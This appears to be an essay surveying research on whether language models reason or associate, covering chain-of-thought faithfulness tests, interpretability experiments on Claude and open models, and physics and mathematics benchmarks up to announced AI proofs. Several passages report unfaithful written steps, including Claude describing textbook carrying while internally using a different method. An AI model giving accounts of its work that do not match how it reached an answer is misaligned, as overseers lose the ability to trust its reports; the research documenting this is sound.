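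In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' written steps, for example by adding mistakes or paraphrasing. How much the models' answers depended on the steps varied by task, from heavily to very little. Larger and more capable models wrote less faithful steps on most of the tasks. This may be because stronger models can solve more of the questions without the steps. The models tested predate the current kind of reasoning training.

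Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 newer models on GSM8K problems. They gave each model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one wrong calculation, and asked it to finish the solution. Each model did this for 100 problems.

| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
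| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The paper marks only the first two drops as statistically significant, which can't be right. Both versions use the same 100 problems, so Llama's 35-point drop is more than six standard errors. Even GPT-5.2's 7-point drop is probably not due to chance.

In one problem, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons and gives half of them away. The altered solution gives the sum as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini continued from there and answered 27. Aravindan and Kejriwal treat this as a failure, which it is for a user, but it also shows that GPT-4o mini's answer depended on the written step, as faithful reasoning requires. A model that got 28 from the same beginning might have checked the sum, or it might have memorized the problem, which comes from GSM8K, a dataset that has been public since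 2021.

The completions can help tell these apart. When a solution contained the line 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash's completion labelled it a typo, replaced 89 with 33 and reached the right total. Mistral Large's completion included a statement that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then used the right value without identifying the error. A reader can easily see the correction in Gemini's text, but would have to compare Mistral's with the original solution to find it.

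The other changes lowered accuracy less. Removing steps lowered it by about 2 points on average, and adding irrelevant ones by less than half a point. A false claim attributed to the problem's author lowered it by about 3 points, mostly in smaller models. When told that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the whole problem rather than adopting the false sum, and answered 60 instead of 45.

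All these errors were in solutions that the researchers supplied. A model may treat a supplied solution as an instruction to follow, or check it more carefully than its own work, so the results don't show how often it would catch its own mistakes.

### Which of the two matters

Steps can be valid without being faithful. An engineer who has checked every line of a calculation can rely on the result however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when deciding whether the model reasoned, because reasoning means reaching the answer through the steps. A valid derivation shows that the answer can be reached soundly, but the model may have reached it another way.

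Valid steps can still be indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. When a program picks new numbers for a problem, the right intermediate values are unlikely to be in the training text, so a model that writes them must have computed them somehow, though it may have chosen the formula by association.

Unfaithful steps also do not prove that a model answered by association. It may have reasoned within its forward passes, or in a chain of thought that the user never sees, and then written a neater account. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a proof without the guesses and dead ends that led them to it.

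## What do studies of models' internal workings show?

Researchers with access to a network can record the numbers it computes before it writes each token, as well as read the text it writes. In a forward pass, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of the text, and the next layer uses them in its own computation. If a model answers the bypass question with 360 litres, its activations may contain the tank's conversion of 8/9 even if the model never wrote it down.

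### Reading, changing and tracing

Researchers could look for the 8/9 by training a probe, a small separate formula that predicts a quantity from the activations. They would run the model on thousands of bypass questions with different numbers, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the conversion well, the activations contain information about it.

That doesn't mean the model uses the information. A passer-by could tell the time from an office building's shadow even if nobody inside uses it for that. In the bypass problem, the tank's conversion is 0.8 divided by 0.9, and both numbers follow directly from the question, so a flexible probe might do the division itself. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a probe may be able to read several descriptions of the same situation from a model's activations but can't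 show which of them the model relies on.

An intervention can. Researchers make the same change from 8/9 to 7/8 as in the test of written steps, but in the activations, and see whether the answer becomes 315 litres. In symbols, a probe estimates $P(b \mid h)$, the probability of an intermediate result $b$ given the activations $h$, while an intervention estimates

$$P\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(b = b')\big),$$

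the probability of an answer $y$ when someone sets the intermediate result to $b'$.

Interventions can mislead too. Deleting part of a network may lower accuracy only because it damages the network. If the model has a second route to the answer, deleting the first may have little effect even if the model normally uses it. A swap that produces a specific new answer, predicted in advance, is much stronger evidence of what the swapped part does.

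Influence tracing goes back to the training data, to find which documents made an answer more likely. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare, but this costs far too much to do for millions of documents. Researchers instead estimate the effect of giving document $d$ slightly more weight in training on the log-probability of answer $a$:

$$I(d,a) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p(a)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(d).$$

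The two gradients describe which changes to the parameters $\theta$ would make the answer and the document, respectively, more probable, and $H$ describes how much such changes would worsen the model's fit to the rest of its training data. A document has a large influence if learning it changes the parameters in a way that makes the answer more probable.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

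Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They had it complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. A model could do the same, or it could go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two names often appear together.

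Single neurons in a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, in which 30 million artificial units called features approximate what the neurons do. A feature often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then calculated which features strengthened which others as the model produced its answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make the answer "Austin" more likely.

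This described only the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Claude name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found by asking the same question about Oakland, it answered Sacramento.

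Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce Sacramento, so Claude must have been able to use the state as an intermediate result. But the researchers also found direct links from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route. The experiment doesn't measure how much each normally contributes to the answer.

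Each step is also a learned association, the first between Dallas and Texas and the second between Texas and Austin. The combination is more than an association because the second step works on whatever the first one produces.

### A diagnosis that nobody had mentioned

One example is close to an exam question. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. Preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, does not appear in the question.

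Lindsey and colleagues found that features for preeclampsia and for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active in Claude at the same time. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. Claude had evidently represented a diagnosis, used it to choose the question and kept an alternative available.

The researchers describe this as a simple textbook case. Pregnancy and blood pressure contributed more to the preeclampsia features than the other findings did. Both are central to the diagnosis, so a doctor might weigh them the same way, but a model that relied on them too much could misdiagnose a patient whose other symptoms suggested a different condition.

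Another case was less clear. For a man with fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude's follow-up question was about chest pain, which is a good way to tell heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But the man's symptoms gave only weak input to the features for the second condition. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had compared the two conditions or just relied on a general link between chest pain and heart cases.

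### Adding 36 and 59

Claude used two methods at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

Combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit is a sound way to add, though schools don't teach addition this way. If the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number within that distance has the right last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the standard textbook method of carrying the 1.

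Claude also used parts of this method outside arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and adding 36 gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which would not happen if Claude were looking up the year in a stored list of citations.

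In another example, Claude correctly completed (4 + 5) * 3 with 27. Features for 4 + 5 normally make the model more likely to output 9. According to the researchers' diagram, other features detected that a multiplication followed and passed the 9 on as an intermediate result.

### How much the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model is imperfect, and it reuses the original model's attention (which moves information between tokens) without explaining it. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. For instance, to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to raise the relevant features to six times their normal level.

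The method can fail on a question that Claude answered by reasoning, or succeed on one that it answered by association, so the figure of a quarter doesn't estimate how often Claude reasons. The examples show that Claude can compute and use intermediate results without writing them down, but not how often it does so in an exam.

### A bag of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in the open models Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. The models had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 immediately. To find out which components affected the answer, the researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

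In the second half of that network, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough for good performance. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded when, for example, the first number was even. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers. Leaving out the other parts of the network, the score of a possible answer $r$ to a sum $x$ is

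$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_n a_n(x)\,v_n(r),$$

where $a_n(x)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the sum and $v_n(r)$ is how much it favours $r$.

Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

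More rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support. Such an error would look to a grader like a careless slip in a step-by-step procedure, but the model had no such procedure.

The researchers note that they defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have seen patterns that make sense to people and missed others. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit, as taught in school. A model that reads single digits might learn a different method, and a reasoning model can write out the calculation in steps.

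### Two facts in one pass

The Dallas example is a single case, and larger tests of the same ability gave uneven results. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, a model from 2023. A model that takes both steps has to recall Stevie Wonder and then his mother.

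To test the first step, the researchers changed the song in the prompt to "Superstition" and measured whether Stevie Wonder's name became more prominent in the model's activations. It did about 70% of the time. To test the second, they increased this internal recall and measured whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did about 60% of the time. Chance would give 50% on each test. If the model either took the step or produced a random change, the correction used for guessing in exams implies that it took the first step about 40% of the time and the second about 20%.

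Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Multiplying their separate success rates, 70% and 60%, gives nearly the same figure, so the second test succeeded about equally often whether or not the first had. Success varied widely by kind of question, and for up to 23% of the kinds, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

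*Superstition* is a famous song, so a model might have memorized the combined fact from its training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports tests that rule this out. Researchers taught invented facts to models including GPT-4o and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Perhaps a fact has to appear in many contexts before a model can use it as an intermediate step.

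Newer models are better at this. Greenblatt's early 2026 post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, describes tests with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts can have linked Tesla's age at death to radon. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. The older Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, though it did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

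If every step were equally reliable, a score of 60% on two-step questions would imply 46% on three-step questions, and 31% would imply 17%. The actual scores are lower, perhaps because fewer layers remain for a third step, or because the longer questions used harder facts.

### What a newer model holds in mind

Anthropic researchers studied more recent models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. To find it, they measured how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged over a thousand texts:

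$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

This lets them translate the activations into a list of words that the model is inclined to say, now or later.

In one experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ without writing out the calculation. Partway through the copying, the list contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting. In another experiment, Claude thought of a sport, and the list showed soccer. When the researchers swapped the activations for soccer with those for rugby, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

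Only a small part of the activations seems to work this way. For a typical concept, it made up 6–7% of the variation. Yet when the researchers swapped two concepts using that part alone, the new concept was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest of the activations. When they suppressed this part, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

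If this is right, association and reasoning depend partly on different activations in the same model, and removing one leaves much of the other intact. However, the method only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many technical terms, and it produces mostly noise in the first third of the network.

Attempts to classify whole exams by internal activity are at an earlier stage. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 benchmarks, including biomedical ones, by how widely Qwen2.5-7B spread its attention over each question and how many of its activations were close to zero. It found systematic differences between benchmarks that mostly need facts and those that mostly need inference. Some of the differences may come from question length, because attention can spread further over a long question. The paper makes no causal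 claims, and a pattern for a whole benchmark can't show how the model answered any one question.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the force between a planet and its sun is

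$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like this law by training it further on a few known forces and having it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a model that already represented masses and distances should have learned quickly. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

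A planet's mass can't be worked out from its orbit around a much heavier sun, because the mass hardly affects the orbit. That would make this test unfair if the model had only the orbit, but the researchers also gave it two known forces from each test system, which would be enough to determine the missing constant. Another model they trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

In the same study, a model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. The model had kept what it needed for its training task and lost other details. Predicting orbits doesn't require knowledge of forces either, since Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) explains why the law fails to emerge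 in terms of the built-in assumptions that guide what a transformer learns.

These were specialised models that had not been trained on physics texts, so the result doesn't show that language models haven't learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without labelling them as forces. The models had to fill in the other values, and most of their predictions were poor. A physicist might have guessed that the values were forces and noticed that multiplying each one by the squared distance gives the same number. But the models also had to print all 450 values, so some may have lost accuracy because the task was long and repetitive.

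### Plans and procedures

Other experiments with specialised models were more encouraging. Ye and colleagues, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained small transformers on synthetic school maths problems. They generated the problems with a program so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. Each problem defined many quantities in terms of one another, some of which were irrelevant to the question. Before a model wrote the first word of its solution, the researchers could use probes to tell from its activations which quantities it would need. The models then usually calculated only those quantities, in a workable order. They also solved problems that needed more steps than any in their training data.

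This hidden plan makes the mistakes about small kiwis look less like a basic limit. A model that has practised on problems with irrelevant quantities can learn to leave them out. But Ye and colleagues found the plan with probes, which can't establish that the models followed it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also warns that the field's reliance on toy models and synthetic data limits how far its findings apply.

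Lindsey and colleagues intervened on a plan, though in poetry. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the line began. The researchers then inserted a different planned word in each of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often changing the rest of the line to fit. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

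Ruis and colleagues, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), used influence tracing to compare factual questions with simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line. For factual questions, the most influential pretraining documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For maths problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. They tended to show a procedure, as a formula or in code, and a document that influenced one slope problem usually influenced others.

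This is good evidence that the models weren't retrieving stored answers to the maths problems. But a model that filled in a learned template for slopes would depend on the same documents. The researchers could search only a sample of the training text, so they may have missed documents that contained an answer.

### When do rules add up to reasoning?

Simple rules can together form a complete method, as Claude's two routes to 95 do. The phrase "bag of heuristics" obscures this because it suggests a collection of tricks that happen to work, and people often use it to mean that a model isn't really reasoning. People who add on paper also rely on memorised sums of single digits, yet everyone accepts that they can add.

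The fact that each neuron follows a simple rule is also not evidence that the whole network cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the Redescription Fallacy.

The stronger case against the models is that their rules can be unreliable or inconsistent. Some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found responded to most, but not all, of the sums they should have. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model behaved as if gravity followed a different law in each sample. More such rules might improve predictions for familiar solar systems, but they wouldn't give the model a single law that also works for unfamiliar ones.

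The definition of reasoning used here also requires the rules to build on one another. In the subtraction models, most of the rules contribute to the answer in parallel, so a single calculation is closer to recall than to reasoning, much as it is for an adult who knows that 6 + 9 is 15. In the Dallas example, the second step uses the result of the first, and changing that result changes the answer in the expected way. This is reasoning, although it is short and both steps rely on association.

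A model could combine the two in the same way on a longer exam problem, such as the reactor with a bypass. Of these interventions, the preeclampsia case is the closest to a professional exam question.

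## What do results on new and unsolved problems show?

Anyone with a new problem can use it to test a frontier model, even though few people can inspect the model's activations. If nobody has published the answer, the model can't have memorised it.

Even when a problem is new, the training text may contain every method needed to solve it. A student who solves an unfamiliar integral by substitution and then integration by parts learned both techniques from a book and worked out only the combination herself. Whether combining known methods counts as reasoning depends on how the solver chooses which ones to combine.

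Suppose a solver knows 1,000 techniques, and the solution takes five of them in the right order. There are $1000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences, too many to try at random, so the solver needs a way to narrow the choice at each step. It could rely on habit, choosing techniques that usually follow one another in textbooks, or it could use the result of the previous step, which shows what is still missing. A solver guided by those results is reasoning, in the sense used here, even if every technique is a century old. Habit works well on new problems that resemble old ones, so it matters how much a new problem differs from them.

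### Fifty unpublished calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could do a typical calculation in about a day or less. Many contributors took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed the conditions so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

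Five agents (language models connected to tools, such as a programming environment) tried each problem once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

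Astra's solutions cost less than $3 each on average. The test had only 50 problems, so Astra's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from 89% to almost 100%.

At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. But when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. Astra can't have copied the official solutions in these cases, because its answers contradicted them. However, the specialists looked again only when Astra disagreed with them, so nobody would have noticed a mistake that Astra and a specialist both made. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks.

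Memory clearly played a large part. Without web search, Astra failed three problems it had solved with search and solved no new ones, but a split that uneven would happen by chance a quarter of the time even if search made no difference. Yet many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, and one uses notation that a person couldn't interpret without looking up the original paper. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

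But remembering the right paper was not enough. One problem asks for the Page time of a black-string configuration, roughly the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising. A published paper had done a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where they become singular. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated lengths where the problem needs areas, which would have been right in three dimensions. One would expect these mistakes from association, since each model took a formula from a similar problem. Astra and Opus solved the problem with web search, so they must have adapted the formulas.

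Opus made a similar mistake on one fluid problem, using the starting conditions from a paper it had found online instead of the ones given in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web search.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they extend a known result with known techniques. The one problem that no agent solved required working backwards from a given curve to an equation that would produce it. The researchers kept this problem even though its wording stretches the meaning of some terms, so the failure is weak evidence of a general difficulty with working backwards.

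### Wrong answers that were right

Mistakes in the official solutions are a much bigger problem in public benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, mostly from Yale, examine six benchmarks on which frontier models seemed to do poorly. Each physicist reviewed questions from their own subfield and sorted the apparent failures into three categories. In a model error, the question and the official answer are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the automatic grader rejects its answer. In a benchmark error, the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the official answer is wrong.

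Three of the benchmarks draw on public sources such as textbooks and examinations. For these, the physicists looked at all 152 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The cause was a grader error for 91 questions, a benchmark error for 57 and a mistake by the model for four.

Some of the grader's errors are obvious. One question is about the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth ball on top, where each ball weighs $P$. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The official answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$, is the same number, but the grader compared how the two expressions were written and gave no credit.

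The physicists then repaired or dropped the faulty questions, and the models took the tests again with a better grader. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's results. The last column gives the average number of right answers in one pass through the test, which is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 27 → 79 |
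| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 76 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23 → 47 |

The scores before and after don't cover the same questions, which matters most for HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The number of right answers there fell slightly, so the whole rise from 47.3% to 78.7% comes from dropping 86 questions that the physicists judged faulty.

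Dropping the faulty questions was reasonable, since failing a faulty question is no evidence against a model. But the physicists had looked for faults only in questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Any question where it had matched a wrong official answer stayed in and counted as correct. So 78.7% is probably somewhat too high, though 47.3% is certainly much too low. On PRISM-Physics, by contrast, the number of right answers rose from 13 to 70, which dropping questions could not have caused.

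The CritPt result has a different weakness. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official solutions, so their physicists worked out their own, and they had specialists for only 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before any repairs, so most of the rise came from the change in evaluation. The repairs were often small. One question about the energy of a magnetic model doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

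A low score, then, doesn't settle the question either. The 32.3% on CritPt doesn't prove that models fail on problems that aren't in textbooks, because even a physicist who reasoned perfectly would have lost marks to ambiguous questions and faulty grading.

The failures that remain after an audit are much more informative. On 45 of the retained questions, GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. One of these questions asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that count the symmetries of a particle diagram. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals. Physicists normally divide by these factors, so the model probably added the reciprocals out of habit. In another question, a projectile explodes in flight and the model has to reason about where the fragments land. In all four attempts, it used the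 motion of the centre of mass, which works if the fragments land at the same time, but the question allows them to land at different times. Careless slips would vary between attempts, but the model repeated the same error in all four attempts at each question.

### Choosing the right physics

Most exam questions make it fairly clear which part of physics they need, but a researcher has to work that out. In *PRL-BENCH*, Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned 100 recent papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into tasks that state a goal but not how to reach it. They gave six models a programming environment without web search. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100. For most of the models, about half of the errors came from choosing an unsuitable physical model or formula, and 20–30% were calculation errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, since 64% of its errors were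 incomplete or unsupported answers.

The researchers mainly blame a lack of specialist knowledge. But they also observe that models often relied on theoretical templates that only partly matched the problem, especially in the physics of materials. This is a form of association that more knowledge might not fix. The Yale audit also gives some reason to doubt the total score. Specialists checked the tasks, but GPT-5 graded the answers and intermediate results against fixed criteria, so a valid but unusual approach could have lost marks.

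*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares familiar and altered physics. In 63 of its problems, the model must derive a published result. The other 43 change something in a published theory, such as a symmetry or a boundary condition, and the model must work out which of the original arguments still hold. A problem counts as solved only if every part is right.

Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68% of the published problems and 74% of the altered ones, while Qwen3.7-Max solved 52% of the published problems and 19% of the altered ones. The two sets contain different problems, so either model's change is weak evidence by itself. But if the altered problems were simply harder, GPT-5.6 Sol's score should have fallen too. Qwen seems to have depended much more on arguments it had already seen. With tools, Qwen solved 40% of the altered problems. Across all five models, tools cut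 the number of calculation errors from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors, such as using an argument that no longer applies, stayed at about the same level.

Worked examples may help with that. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 access to Maple, an algebra program, and nine problems about modified theories of gravity. In each problem, Claude had to work out which ripples in spacetime and matter can move independently. One problem concerned a well-known theory. The other eight, which had no published solutions, covered two new kinds of theory, with different backgrounds and types of ripple.

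Claude solved three of the nine problems when given a written recipe and no examples. It solved five with ten worked examples in the prompt, five with three general examples, and seven with three examples tailored to its earlier mistakes. Hell and Thiele, who tailored those examples, conclude that worked examples are essential and that an abstract description is not enough.

The numbers are too small for such a firm conclusion. With the tailored examples, Claude solved the same three problems as with the recipe, plus four more. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight. The tailored examples also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers wrote them after seeing how Claude failed on these problems. The researchers also turned off Claude's extended thinking in the main experiment, though turning it on with a small allowance helped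 very little.

One of Claude's solutions is more interesting than the totals. Textbooks often simplify the well-known theory by introducing an extra field, and Claude did so too. With the three general examples, it then recombined what it knew by using the same trick on one of the new theories, which was a good choice and worked. But the trick is valid only if a certain second derivative is not zero, and Claude's solution ignored that condition. As with the exploding projectile, Claude knew how to use the method better than it knew when the method applies. Hell and Thiele passed the solution anyway.

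### From First Proof to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has produced the strongest results on new problems. Those results were mixed as recently as June 2026, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Mathematicians had started First Proof to test AI on questions that working mathematicians care about. In a pilot round in February, companies' internal systems did far better than the models they sold to the public. The second round therefore admitted only public models, and the organisers paid experts to grade the proofs.

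ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven, using the same model but letting it consult Claude, Gemini and others when it got stuck. The totals are ranges because some proofs had flaws on the border between minor and serious. The models were good at finding obscure references, and much of their success came from recombining familiar techniques over unusually many attempts. In one case the AI used a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

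In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Human mathematicians had already done some of the groundwork. In 2013, Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder to look for a similar breakdown in a related set of equations, as Quanta Magazine explains. Rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof circulated before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A proof's origins matter when judging whether a model recalled it, because a search of the published literature can't reveal work that exists only in private drafts.

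In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

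AI systems have made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, an AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Human experts worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

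On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that independent checks of all 175,187 files, including one with a second, separately written checker, found no errors or hidden assumptions.

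The proof combines old and new ideas. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it has one hard estimate, about sums over prime numbers, and two well-understood transformations that turn this estimate into the hypothesis. The tools for the estimate are also known, including the theta lift, which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Surprisingly, the proof chains together about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts to control the primes up to $x$, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Claude suggested this length after Alpöge had steered the work towards a setting where such a chain made sense.

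Judging how much else is new will take time, because people still understand only part of the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several models, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. A computer has verified every step of the proof, but mathematicians haven't yet explained in ordinary terms why the main estimate holds.

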